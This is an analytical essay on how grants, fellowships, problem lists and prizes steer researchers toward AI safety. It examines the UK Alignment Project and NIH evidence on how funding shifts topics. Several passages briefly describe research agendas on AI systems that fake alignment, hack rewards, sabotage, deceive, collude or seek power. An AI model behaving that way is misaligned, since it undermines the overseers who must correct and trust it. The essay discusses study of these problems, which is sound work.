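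Bandyopadhyay wants the British government to insist on open publication and to tie the work to its own priorities for testing AI. The government is well placed to ask for this while the terms are not yet settled. His warning is a forecast, since researchers had produced nothing under the pledge when he gave it.

There is a good case for accepting the offer. Koopman points out that public funders would struggle to pay for this much computing. Academics with their own supply could run large experiments on open-weight models without asking a model developer for anything. Nvidia sells chips to most of the leading developers, so it would probably mind less than they would if a study found fault with a particular model. However, the pledge does little for theorists such as Bergemann and Morris, whose work is not limited by a lack of computing.

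### Fellowships

Paying researchers can be a more direct way for a company to make it easier for them to switch topics. Anthropic's fellows programme supports researchers for about four months. The grant-finding site Granted reports a stipend of £2,310 a week for fellows in Britain and roughly $60,000 of computing for each fellow. It puts the total at more than $75,000, which looks low. Seventeen weeks of the British stipend come to about £39,000, so with computing the total is probably over $100,000.

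This is a generous way to try out a new field, because a fellow gets a salary, computing power and experienced colleagues without first giving up an academic career. The colleagues may matter most, because a mentor at Anthropic can write the kind of recommendation that, in the study by Xiang and colleagues, seemed to help applicants who were changing fields.

Mentors also determine much of what fellows work on. They can supervise only what they understand, and they propose projects close to their own. A company with ten mentors in interpretability and none in economics will produce fellows in interpretability, even if its published list gives both subjects equal space. Stated priorities, such as those of OpenAI's fellowship, further influence what fellows work on.

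Companies also have an interest in recruitment. According to Granted, people apply to Anthropic's programme through the company's careers page. Over four months of joint work, the company learns much more about a fellow than it would from an interview, and the fellow learns whether the company is a good place to work. This may benefit both of them, as well as AI safety. But a fellow who then joins Anthropic has left the university, so the programme may increase the number of safety researchers while reducing the number of independent ones.

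A company can instead fund a researcher who stays at a university. Mace AI is supporting a doctoral student at the University of Virginia for the 2026–27 academic year, with an option to renew. The student works in the Aikyam Lab of Chirag Agarwal, an assistant professor of data science. The funding supports research on interpretability, explainability, safety and trustworthiness, including new methods for evaluating AI agents. Mace AI attacks the agents that other companies use, as a hacker would, to find their weaknesses first. According to the UVA School of Data Science, Mace AI's chief scientist, Greg Frank, said the company was paying for the research because universities like Virginia generate ideas that it could not produce alone.

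Agarwal's lab already worked on these subjects with other companies, so Mace AI probably didn't have to redirect anyone. It chose a lab whose research was close to its business and paid for more of the same. This can still influence a field, because labs that attract gifts can train more students than labs that don't. An American doctorate often takes five years or more, and a student whose funding comes up for renewal after one year has a reason to stay on topics the sponsor likes, even if the sponsor never asks.

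### The AI Safety Fund

Several companies also fund research jointly. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry association, the Frontier Model Forum, and that October they started the AI Safety Fund with more than $10 million. Some of the money came from philanthropists, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The fund makes grants to outside researchers through calls for proposals on specific subjects, which have included biosecurity, cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents.

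A pooled fund makes it harder for one company to favour research that makes its own product look good, because its rivals are paying too. It offers less protection when the companies share the same interests. They all want to know whether criminals could use a model to design a pathogen or break into a network, but they have little reason to pay for a study of whether AI companies keep their safety promises. Such a study might be left out of a call for proposals even if no company objected to it.

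The fund has also become less independent of its sponsors. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran it at first, but Meridian closed in 2025 and the Forum, an industry body, took over. The awards may be just as good as before. OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, by contrast, went to a government institute's fund.

### Foundation and public money

Researchers who don't want company money can apply elsewhere, often for larger sums. Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million in five months under its *Request for Proposals* (2025). Thinking Machines Lab would have to award 800 grants of the full $50,000 to match that. Nvidia's pledge has a higher stated value, but it is for computing time, which can't cover a postdoctoral researcher's salary.

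| Programme | What it gives | Who can get it | What the sponsor gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines safety grants | Up to $50,000 in credits | Individuals and organisations, but not government staff | Approval before publication, a licence to the results, users for Tinker |
| Nvidia pledge | $50 million of computing a year for five years | UK researchers, with a share for BOLD, SOFAIR and Imperial | Research on its chips and agent software, goodwill |
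| Anthropic fellows | Stipend and about $60,000 of computing | Individuals, including newcomers to safety | Work on its mentors' topics, possible recruits |
| Mace AI doctoral place | One year's support, renewable | One student in the Aikyam Lab | Ideas close to its business |
| AI Safety Fund | Grants from a pool of over $10 million | Outside researchers | Answers to questions the companies share |
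| Open Philanthropy call | $50,000 to $5 million a grant | Researchers and research organisations, including newcomers | Work on topics it favours |

Open Philanthropy applicants could also request money for things that credits can't cover, such as salaries on projects lasting six months to two years or start-up funding for a new professor's lab. Start-up funding gives safety researchers a reason to stay at a university, which a company fellowship may encourage them to leave. Applicants first submitted a 300-word expression of interest, and the foundation encouraged people who had "barely thought about" its topics to send one. It described the call as partly an experiment to gauge demand for funding.

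The foundation was also more open than most companies about which topics it preferred. It listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites, including tests of whether a model pretends to be aligned during training. It said it would set a high bar for three others, and advised applicants to choose different areas if they could. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list was "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with" and said it was not a ranking of what mattered most. Mentors and reviewers in company programmes probably also favour what they know.

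In 2025, one of the larger private calls for AI safety proposals, run by a foundation, discouraged conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, new approaches to aligning superintelligence, and more transparent model designs. OpenAI's proposed division of labour would leave conceptual work to outsiders, so a theorist who followed it would have been discouraged from applying to this call. Foundations can leave gaps in research funding as companies do, although for different reasons.

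Public and private money can be hard to separate. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation opened a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, with $20 million for research on AI systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions. Open Philanthropy supplied part of that sum and helped make the topic a federal priority, though federal reviewers made the awards. The programme had an advantage over company credits because federal grants normally help pay a university's overheads.

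Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, defines its topics more broadly. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out dozens of questions under three aims: to understand and predict misalignment, to find measurements and remedies that still work in new conditions, and to supervise systems that outperform people or interact with one another. Applicants don't have to match a question word for word if their project serves the same scientific purpose, which leaves more room for good ideas that aren't on the list.

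Many of these questions also appear on Thinking Machines Lab's list. Like Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences, the company asks about reward hacking and, in some form, whether a model's written reasoning can be trusted. The overlap suggests that the company didn't simply invent problems to sell credits. These problems may be the important ones, but it may also be that the people who write such lists read the same papers and consult the same experts. Schmidt Sciences says that experts from industry, as well as from universities and non-profits, informed its agenda.

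A company would be less comfortable sponsoring a few of the foundation's questions. Schmidt Sciences asks how evaluations can account for developers knowing more about their models than evaluators do, and when developers have an incentive to reveal what a model can do. It also wants evaluations that stay valid when a developer is deliberately trying to score well on them. Good answers would help regulators and customers catch a developer that was hiding something. A developer could still fund this research, and an honest one might want to, but it would be helping others check up on it.

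## What happened when the UK's Alignment Project joined a problem list to money?

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with about £15 million and a list of problems for researchers to work on. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and public funders in Britain and Canada. The £15 million was a lot for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder of such work, had spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

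UK AISI wanted to attract researchers who were new to alignment. In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, it said that solving the problem would take experts from many fields "who may have never considered this topic before".

### A problem list for other disciplines

UK AISI sorted its problems by academic discipline, and in *Our priority research areas* it suggests that readers skip to their own. Most problems come with a short summary, a reason they matter, some smaller questions and a reading list. In its introduction on the forum LessWrong, the Alignment Project says it chose areas that AI safety researchers currently underrate. This is the list writers' own judgement, much like Anthropic's use of "underexplored".

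UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* is written for complexity theorists, who study how much computing different problems require. It gives the most space to debate, in which AI systems argue and a human judges which of them gave the most truthful and useful information. The hope is that people could use debate to supervise systems whose work they can't check directly. In a newer version, prover-estimator debate, one system breaks its answer into smaller claims and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true.

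A proof shows that, under certain assumptions, the first system's claims will mostly be correct. But the proof relies on an algorithm that takes exponential time, so the work could double with each small increase in the problem's size and soon exceed what any real computer can do. UK AISI suspects that the exponential time is unavoidable and asks readers to "prove the claim, or find a counterexample".

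A complexity theorist can start on that question without having a view on how dangerous AI is. Because it has a definite answer, it is also one of the few safety problems that AI systems could now attempt the way they attempt open problems in mathematics. An answer would still leave much unsettled, including systematic human error, which UK AISI lists as a separate problem because a debater might win by exploiting a bias that all the judges share.

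UK AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory* lists a different set of problems for economists. One starts from a 2015 result by the economist Gabriel Carroll, who showed that when an employer doesn't know everything a worker might do, the safest contract pays the worker a fixed share of the output. If the worker gets a tenth, the employer gets the other nine tenths, so their earnings rise and fall together whatever methods the worker discovers.

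The result assumes that the worker can't severely harm the employer, for example through sabotage. That assumption isn't safe for an advanced AI system, so UK AISI asks researchers to find the best arrangement when such harm is possible, given that making it less likely may also make the system less useful. An economist would recognise this as an ordinary research question with one assumption removed.

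The list is uneven, and UK AISI attributes this mostly to what its own staff and collaborators had worked on. Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's chief scientist at the time, had proposed debate with colleagues at OpenAI in 2018. Some of the people who called these areas underrated had spent years working on them, though debate may still deserve the attention.

### From 800 applications to 60 grants

Applicants had six weeks to describe their problem in up to 500 words, their planned results in another 500, and their budget in 200. They also had to choose which part of the list their project addressed. A researcher with a project already under way could pick the closest heading.

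UK AISI reports receiving more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. Its researchers screened them for relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team's ability to deliver, and shortlisted 101. The published timetable allowed one week for this first review.

Each shortlisted team then had three or four weeks to improve its proposal with help from a UK AISI researcher, called a research sponsor. Sponsors did not sit on the panel that assessed the finished proposals, so that nobody would judge a project they had helped to write. A selection board made the final decisions. In February 2026, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries.

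The published figures give the success rate, the average grant and OpenAI's share of the fund:

- Success rate: 60 / 800 = 7.5%, or slightly less, since there were more than 800 applications
- Success rate after shortlisting: 60 / 101 = 59%
- Average grant: £27 million / 60 = £450,000
- OpenAI's share: £5.6 million / £27 million = 21%

The average grant size is approximate because UK AISI described the £27 million as available in February, while *The Alignment Project* later said that the fund had awarded more than that to over 60 projects. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. The average is roughly 12 times the largest Thinking Machines grant, and researchers could spend the money on salaries and overheads as well as computing.

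Newcomers probably gained most from the research sponsors, who gave them a contact in the new field, much as recommenders did for the applicants Xiang and colleagues studied. Sponsors also stay in touch with successful teams, usually through monthly calls.

Other rules were less welcoming. In *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), UK AISI told people changing careers that it was less likely to approve applicants who couldn't show successful work "in the field". It also refused to pay for training because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already. These rules favor a professor who can apply familiar methods to alignment over someone who needs a year to learn the subject.

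None of the five criteria concerned whether the research would have happened without the grant, so the Alignment Project's reviewers could give a high score to good work that was going to happen anyway. For its Challenge Fund, which offers up to £200,000 a project, UK AISI does request research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding" (*Grants*).

### The people who won

UK AISI's economics problems cite Bergemann and Morris's earlier papers on what people choose to reveal and on designing rules that still work when the designer's assumptions are wrong. The two economists then won the grant for their study of how AI systems adapt and what these systems remember. The pair also want to design rules and institutions for AI systems already in use, which could help policymakers as well as developers.

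Bergemann and Morris were just the kind of researchers the problem list was meant to reach. The list made it easy for them to take up a new topic because they could keep their methods and change only what they applied them to. They may already have been considering the topic, however, so the good fit doesn't establish that they found it through the list.

Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model during training. Developers struggle to predict which of many possible solutions an optimiser will reach. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca had developed an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The grant will pay to test it at larger scale, and to test whether researchers can use that predictability to steer training away from simple, misaligned solutions.

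The project will also test whether a change to the model's design makes training faster and improves performance. Any AI company would want those gains, even if it didn't care about alignment. More predictable training would also be valuable for safety, so the project isn't just other work relabelled as alignment research, but reviewers can't easily separate the two benefits.

LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI, in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible, which should make it less likely to deceive. Bengio also sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board. UK AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first quality review onwards, which presumably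 meant excluding him from the review of LawZero's application.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects. Benjamin Van Roy is building a mathematical model of how training can produce a dangerously misaligned system. John Duchi, a statistician and engineer, leads a team studying what data AI agents need in order to reflect people's honest preferences. Van Roy is also on that team.

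By a rough count, based on what the leaders were known for before the call, newcomers to alignment lead three of these five projects. Bergemann and Morris were known for economics, Silverstein and Ganguli mainly for physics, neuroscience and the theory of neural networks, and Duchi for statistics and optimisation. Of the other two leaders, Bengio had written extensively on AI safety, and Van Roy had co-written a 2024 paper on aligning AI agents.

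We can't generalize from that count to all 60 projects. UK AISI chose three of the five to illustrate the range of its grants, so it had a reason to pick unusual ones, and Stanford was announcing its own professors' success. The classification is also based on a judgement of the researchers' reputations, not a search of everything they had published. Still, the count shows that the fund attracted some established researchers from other fields, the group that Bao and colleagues' work on machine learning suggests is hardest to move.

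### OpenAI's money

OpenAI joined in February 2026 with $7.5 million, about £5.6 million. Microsoft joined at the same time. OpenAI's contribution equals about 12 average grants.

OpenAI says it supports outside researchers because its own mostly develop methods meant to keep pace with its models, and those methods could stop working as AI advances. Other companies that rely on similar methods may then get stuck at the same time. OpenAI therefore wants independent teams to pursue conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any one organisation's roadmap, including work that would still matter if today's dominant methods failed.

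This is a good argument for variety, and LawZero's project fits it well, but the Alignment Project's rules do so less. UK AISI recommended projects of six to 24 months with clear, tangible results, and reviewers considered how the research matched the needs of industry or regulators. A theorist with a strange idea that might take ten years to produce results would have struggled to write a convincing application.

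OpenAI also says that its grant doesn't influence how the fund chooses projects, and only lets it support more of those that reviewers had already approved. The dates support this. UK AISI published its problem list in July 2025 and planned to make its decisions by 19 November, three months before OpenAI's announcement, so the company is unlikely to have influenced the list or the selection criteria. But a sponsor that joins late can see what kind of research a fund supports before giving money.

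OpenAI's statement doesn't cover the other sponsors. Under the guidance, each funder could review applications and score them by its own criteria. Anthropic had backed the fund from the start, so it could have scored proposals, whether or not it did. This arrangement separated funders from grant selection less than a strict arm's-length one would. OpenAI was also indirectly linked to the fund through Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor on the fund's advisory board who had joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The advisers guide the fund's direction and research focus, which is different from choosing its grantees.

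Grantees keep ownership of what they produce, but the fund receives a broad licence to use it. UK AISI left publication restrictions to be settled case by case, depending on the funder. This could be much better for researchers than Thinking Machines Lab's blanket approval requirement, but it is hard to judge without seeing the agreements.

The choice of questions would be open to criticism even if selection were perfectly independent. Economists study the incentives of companies as readily as those of workers, but the problems UK AISI wrote for them are almost entirely about AI systems that might deceive, collude or seek power. None is about a developer that has a reason to release a model too early or hide a bad test result. The omission is understandable without any pressure from a sponsor, because UK AISI had defined its subject as misaligned AI systems. It is also convenient for the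 companies, although UK AISI accepted ideas from outside the list.

### The second round

When UK AISI announced the 60 grants, it said applications for the next round would open that summer. As of August 2026, the project's website still listed applications as closed. UK AISI said on the site that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grant programmes.

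The website gives no reason. Several of the people behind the fund had been leaving. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to California for family reasons and would start a non-profit for alignment research. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of UK AISI's alignment team had joined researchers from Timaeus, an alignment theory group, to found a non-profit called Sequent. The first round had relied on UK AISI's researchers to screen applications and advise applicants, so their departure may have made a second one harder to run, though this is only a guess.

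Sequent has since changed its name to Resolution. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports funding from the foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy. The grant is more than four times the Alignment Project's entire budget. Resolution is hiring theorists and pays well above academic rates. Researchers who moved into alignment theory can therefore continue that work at Resolution, but they may have to leave their universities.

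The existing grants continue, but UK AISI's recommended two-year limit means most should run out by early 2028. People who missed out in the first round could revise their proposals for a later one, but anyone who spent the spring doing so had no round to enter that summer. For professors with permanent posts, this is mostly an inconvenience, because they can return to their old subjects or apply elsewhere. Postdocs face a bigger risk, because someone hired for an 18-month project may have to look for their next job with several papers on alignment and few in the discipline that is hiring.

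## How much does money or prestige change what scientists study?

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, has long used money to steer scientists, and its records provide the best evidence of how well this works. Scientists usually propose their own ideas in open competitions, which accept almost any subject related to health. NIH also sets money aside for particular topics through requests for applications, such as one for new technologies to study the human microbiome, the microbes that live in and on the body.

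In *The Elasticity of Science*, the Harvard economist Kyle Myers (2020) measured how willing scientists are to change research direction in response to NIH calls for proposals. NIH staff told Myers they use the calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas of science where the agency has no active grants. AI companies mean much the same when they call a question underexplored.

To measure how far each call was from each scientist's existing work, Myers used the algorithm that the medical database PubMed uses to suggest related articles. It compares the terms in two documents. A shared term counts for more if both documents use it often and it is rare elsewhere, so two papers that often mention dengue score higher than two that often mention cells. Myers compared the stated aims of each call with each scientist's earlier papers, for a total of about 20 million scientist-call pairs. Scientists applied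 in about one of every 1,800 pairs.

### An application as a bet

In a simplified version of Myers's model, a scientist applies if

p × A > c

where p is the chance of winning, A is the value of the award to the scientist, and c is the cost of moving to the new topic, including lost time and new equipment. Scientists can also enter an open competition or not apply at all, so a call has to beat those options too.

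Suppose a virologist has a 25% chance of winning a $400,000 award. Her expected winnings are $100,000, so she applies if switching topics would cost her less than that. NIH could offer her a bigger award, but this would also attract rivals and lower her chance of winning. To separate the two effects, Myers used scientists' past work to predict how likely each of them was to apply, then added up the predictions to estimate how much competition she would have expected. He couldn't use the number of rivals who actually applied, because an exciting topic attracts everyone at once.

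Similarity mattered much more than money. Myers compared the two in standard deviations, a measure of how much something typically varies. The average chance of applying was 5.5 in 10,000. One standard deviation more money raised it by about 4 in 10,000 if the expected number of rivals stayed the same, and by only 2.4 in 10,000 if that number changed too. One standard deviation more similarity raised it by 16 to 18 in 10,000. In other versions of the calculation, similarity had three to nine times the effect of money.

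Most of this response came from scientists whose work was already very close to the topic. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to the call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Scientists at the 80th percentile were therefore still very unlikely to apply.

### The price of a small move

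Myers estimates that it takes a fourfold increase in expected funding to move a scientist by one standard deviation of similarity. The virologist's expected award would have to rise from $100,000 to $400,000. NIH could offer her $1.6 million at the same one-in-four odds or guarantee her the original $400,000. If the model is right, a funder that chooses its researchers and guarantees their funding can move them as far as one that quadruples a competitive award.

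One standard deviation is not very far. Myers describes a team that has just tested Zika vaccines in monkeys. Past NIH applications suggest that the next project would typically be about as similar to this work as testing a vaccine against SIV, the monkey relative of HIV, in the same species. A monkey trial of a dengue vaccine would be one standard deviation closer. So the team would need four times the expected funding to be as willing to work on the SIV vaccine as on the dengue one.

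Older figures from this research still circulate. The abstract of a 2018 draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the price at an extra $1 million a year. *How Do We Redirect Scientific Investigation?* (Dinerstein, 2019) summarised the draft and also gave a premium of 65% over the award a scientist would otherwise have received. The published abstract has no dollar figure, and the fourfold increase comes from the published article's appendix.

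NIH didn't choose topics or budgets at random, which makes the estimate less certain. If officials put extra money behind topics that scientists dislike, the estimate will understate money's effect. This may have happened, since Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said that his institute used the calls partly to "open up fields that have been relatively neglected". Pressure from Congress may have biased the estimate the other way, because it tends to favour diseases where the scientific opportunities are good. Myers compared each scientist's responses to different calls, so the result doesn't simply reflect some people being bolder than others, but he couldn't measure everything that makes a topic attractive.

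Researchers can also adopt a funding call's vocabulary without changing their work much. Myers used the wording of applications to measure how far applicants had changed direction, so a relabelled project would look like a bigger change than it was. If many applicants did this, a real change of direction costs even more than he estimated.

Scientists often say that funding strongly influences their work. *How scientists interpret and address funding criteria* reports that several researchers continually watched for signs of what funders wanted, and quotes one as saying, "You position yourself where the funding is." Researchers quoted in *How Competition for Funding Impacts Scientific Practice* thought that fashionable topics were more likely to win grants, and one complained that "everyone jumps on the bandwagon". These accounts are compatible with Myers's results if researchers mostly choose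 among topics already within their reach, or change how they describe their work.

The National Cancer Institute, part of NIH, has tried to distinguish researchers who changed topics from those who relabelled existing work. It had attached funding to a list of "provocative questions" about cancer, much as the Alignment Project does with its own list. In its *Analysis of the Focus Shift and Relevance of Grant Applications*, the institute compared the text of applications with the same researchers' earlier NIH applications and with the questions on the list. Writers of problem lists hope for applications that are close to a question but far from the applicant's earlier work. If an application is close to both, the applicant was probably already working on the question. In 52 cases, the institute found no earlier NIH applications. Some of those applicants may have been new to cancer research,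 while others may have had different funders before.

### Costs that money doesn't cover

Some of the barriers to changing fields are social, and a grant can do little about them. *Toward a more scientific science* (2018) reports that after a star scientist dies, outsiders start contributing to the subfield, and their papers are disproportionately likely to be highly cited. It concludes that intellectual, social and resource barriers had been keeping them out. Nobody offered these newcomers a larger award to enter, so apparently they had already been interested in the subject but expected a poor reception.

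AI safety is a small field, and a few people write many of the problem lists and review many of the proposals. An outsider who disagrees with them about what matters may reasonably expect them to be unreceptive, even if a call for proposals invites new ideas.

An urgent problem can also lead researchers to change topics. In 2020, researchers in many fields turned to Covid-19 within months, and many of them started before the plentiful new funding arrived. Someone who becomes convinced that advanced AI is dangerous may similarly switch to safety research even if no grant would make up for what they would give up, so a sponsor might do better by persuading a few researchers of the danger than by offering larger grants.

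Grants may also encourage exploration. *Off the beaten path* (2021) found that scientists were more likely to enter distant fields if they had obtained a grant. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Myers. A grant can give scientists the security to try something unfamiliar, even if few would apply for a grant in an unfamiliar field. But reviewers may also favour adventurous scientists, who would have explored anyway.

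### What sponsors get for the money

Getting scientists to change topics might still be worth the price if those who respond do especially good work. Myers found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than make up for the extra cost of targeted research. He compared applicants who won grants with those who didn't, using a statistical method meant to separate the effect of a grant from the quality of the people who win it.

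The benefit seems to be more papers. Dinerstein reports that in the draft, targeted grants raised their winners' publications by 16% to 24% without improving the standing of the journals. In the draft's words, they "create more not better science". In the published article's appendix, however, Myers found that with the fullest set of controls, winning a grant raised the average standing of a scientist's journals by about 7%, whether the grant was targeted or open.

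New investigators made up about 20% of applicants to NIH's targeted calls, compared with 26% in the open competitions, which matters to a sponsor seeking newcomers. This is a raw comparison, and the calls covered a different mix of subjects than the competitions did. But it fits the rest of Myers's evidence, because a scientist with a long record has more past work that might happen to match a call.

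It is less clear that scientists stay on the new topic. According to Dinerstein, the draft found that many returned to their primary interests once the award ended, and suggested that lasting change would probably take much larger and more sustained investment. Their return is understandable because they still have their old skills and reputation, and the open competitions will still fund their old subject.

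In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked American professors how a hypothetical grant, its size and length varied at random, would affect their research strategy. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but had no such effect on professors without tenure. An extra two years of funding doesn't help much if a tenure committee will judge you before a risky project produces anything. Longer and larger grants also made professors less concerned with speed, which Myers and Tham take as a sign that scientists often race one another to win resources.

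The random assignment is a strength that Myers's NIH data lack. However, the professors only said what they would do, and none had to give up an actual project. The result for tenured professors is still relevant to AI safety, where many grants last two years or less. A longer grant could encourage a tenured economist to try a strange idea about AI systems, while a postdoc would probably need a job that lasts beyond the grant to do the same.

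Career stage may matter for another reason. *Increasing trend of scientists to switch between topics* found that the most productive scientists switched topics less than average in the first 12 years of their careers and more later. Switching early may harm productivity, or young researchers may switch because their first topic is going badly. Seniority doesn't always make people flexible, since Bao and colleagues found that machine learning researchers with past successes adapted more slowly to deep learning. Senior researchers may switch readily when they choose the new topic themselves but resist when the field changes around them.

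### Prizes and the growth of topics

Prestige may influence scientists more cheaply than grants do. A new topic needs enough researchers to review papers fairly and cite one another's results, and joining is risky until they arrive. In *Steering Science with Prizes*, Clancy describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem that widely recognised prizes might solve. A prize shows everyone that a topic is respectable, and each researcher can expect others to notice it too.

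*Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) examined 405 prizes, including the Turing Award in computer science. In total, these prizes were awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. The researchers linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers, and so identified 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines.

They then matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline. For each of the ten years before the prize, the two groups had to be statistically indistinguishable on six measures: papers, citations, citations of the topic's leading scientists, scientists staying in the topic, scientists entering it, and the discipline's most cited scientists working on it.

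Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were producing 40% more papers than the matched topics and had gained 37% more new entrants and 47% more of the discipline's stars. Almost half of the new entrants were publishing for the first time. But growth varied a lot, and only 60% of the prizewinning topics outgrew their own five matches.

Extra funding did not seem to explain why prizewinning topics grew faster than matched topics. Jin and colleagues looked separately at 2,853 prizewinning topics with NIH funding. Before the prize, these topics had about the same NIH funding as their matches or slightly less, and their number of grants stayed roughly flat afterwards. Researchers may have redirected money they already had, which would mean that prestige can influence how scientists spend their grants as well as what they apply for. But universities, foundations and companies also pay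 for research, and Jin and colleagues had no record of that funding.

Citations grew only slightly more when a prize came with money, and somewhat more when it was specific to one discipline. Topics grew most when the prize honoured recent work.

### Were these topics about to grow anyway?

Prize committees consist of experts who try to recognise important work, so they may choose topics that would have grown without the prize. Jin and colleagues are careful to describe their tests as non-causal.

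The matching procedure rules out the simplest version of the objection, that prizes go to topics that are already growing unusually fast. It can't rule out that the committees knew something that wasn't visible in the publication counts. Experts hear about unpublished results at conferences, and they know which topics the best students are choosing. Two topics can have identical publication records for ten years even though people in the discipline know that one has just had a breakthrough.

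The timing supports this suspicion. Prizewinning topics started to pull ahead in the first year after the prize. In many sciences, planning, conducting and publishing a study takes more than a year, so some of the early entrants had probably begun before the announcement. Others may have added a mention of the prizewinning topic to papers they had nearly finished.

The later growth is harder to explain by foresight alone. Depending on the measure, the gap was 17% to 30% after five years and 25% to 55% after ten. A committee would have had to predict the next decade very well. But a head start from any cause can keep a topic growing, because it gives the topic more supervisors, students and papers to build on.

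The finding about recent work fits either explanation. A prize may have more influence while researchers are still deciding what to make of a discovery, but young topics also have more room to grow. Jin and colleagues found no unusual burst of growth in the matched topics at the same time. This makes it less likely that the whole discipline was booming, but it doesn't test whether the committee foresaw which topics would grow.

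The 40% probably overstates the effect of the prizes for these reasons, though the way Jin and colleagues define prizewinning topics could make it too low. Someone who wins a prize for one discovery may have published ten papers on several other subjects, and the study counts all of those subjects as prizewinning topics. A better comparison would use the topics of people who nearly won. An earlier study of the Fields Medal in mathematics compared winners with contenders who had similar records, but it followed their careers rather than the topics they worked on. Doing the same for topics would require shortlists, which most committees keep secret.

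### Whom would $50,000 or £450,000 move?

The value of A in Myers's inequality depends on who receives the award, whether it is Thinking Machines Lab's $50,000 in credits or the Alignment Project's average grant of about £450,000. A machine learning group that already fine-tunes models might value the credits at close to $50,000, while a psychologist who needs to pay participants would value them at almost nothing.

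Changing topics is also easier for some groups than for others. If the machine learning group trains models to follow instructions more reliably, it could use the same models, much of the same code and the same doctoral student to study how to make safeguards survive further training. Credits could well persuade this group to try a safety project, particularly if the student is already curious.

With the Alignment Project's grant, a professor can hire a postdoc who already has the missing skills, instead of spending a year learning them. But even this grant, worth about 12 times as much as the credits, would not move a researcher very far from their current topic by NIH standards. If each further standard deviation required four times as much money, which Myers doesn't show, two would require 16 times as much. The grant would then move someone a little less than two standard deviations further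 than the credits would. In Myers's example, two standard deviations separate the dengue vaccine trial from a new method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses, and a virologist might do either.

By this measure, it is surprising that the Alignment Project attracted economists such as Bergemann and Morris. The text measure probably exaggerates how far they moved, because their work on AI uses new vocabulary but their old methods, and methods take longest to learn. A funder has to pay every time it raises A, whereas a problem list written for one discipline, like UK AISI's, can lower c for everyone who reads it.

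The application process matters too, because researchers pay some costs before they know whether they have won and others only afterwards. If c₁ is the cost of applying and c₂ is the cost of moving after a win, it is worth applying when

p × (A − c₂) > c₁

A one-page application keeps c₁ low, so applying can be worthwhile even when the chance of funding is small. At the Alignment Project, an applicant's overall chance of funding was about 7.5%, which made the average grant worth about £34,000 in expectation. For shortlisted applicants, the chance rose to 59% and the expected value to about £267,000. The fund provided its research advisers at this stage. A newcomer could submit a short first proposal without much preparation, and learn the subject properly after being shortlisted.

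A sponsor could also use prestige to attract researchers. Jin and colleagues' results suggest that a prize should honour recent work and belong to a particular discipline, so an award for new safety research at a respected machine learning conference might be a good start. The prize money could be small. But a committee needs good work to reward, and some safety questions have very little so far; those questions need grants first.

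Switching topics is probably cheaper in machine learning than in biology, although this is an inference, since Myers studied only biomedical scientists. He notes that single pieces of laboratory equipment often cost more than $100,000. A machine learning group can use the same computers for a safety project as for its other work, download the models it needs, and get a first result in weeks. It doesn't need to house animals or establish cell lines. Coding agents can help newcomers set up unfamiliar experiments. If this is right, a one-standard-deviation change in topic might take much less than a fourfold increase in funding.

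However, money may have less influence in machine learning. A biologist who can't win grants may have to close the laboratory, while a computer scientist can do useful work on a modest budget and may have an offer from industry. The field also moves quickly, so researchers who spend a year learning a new topic could fall behind on their old one. A well-funded group might be able to move to safety research easily and still ignore $50,000 in computing credits, because it already has enough computing power and would rather spend its students' time on something else.

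## Have these tools changed what AI safety researchers work on?

Researchers publish far more on AI safety than they did ten years ago, and many of the topics that grew had appeared on problem lists or in funding calls. But nobody seems to have published a study that separates the effect of the lists and grants from that of other events, such as the release of ChatGPT. Most of the evidence is paper counts, acknowledgements and dates.

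### Counting safety papers

The LessWrong post *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* gives the most detailed count of AI safety papers. It used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at the three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classified 2,328 of them, or 4.2%, as AI safety.

| Conference year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
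|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
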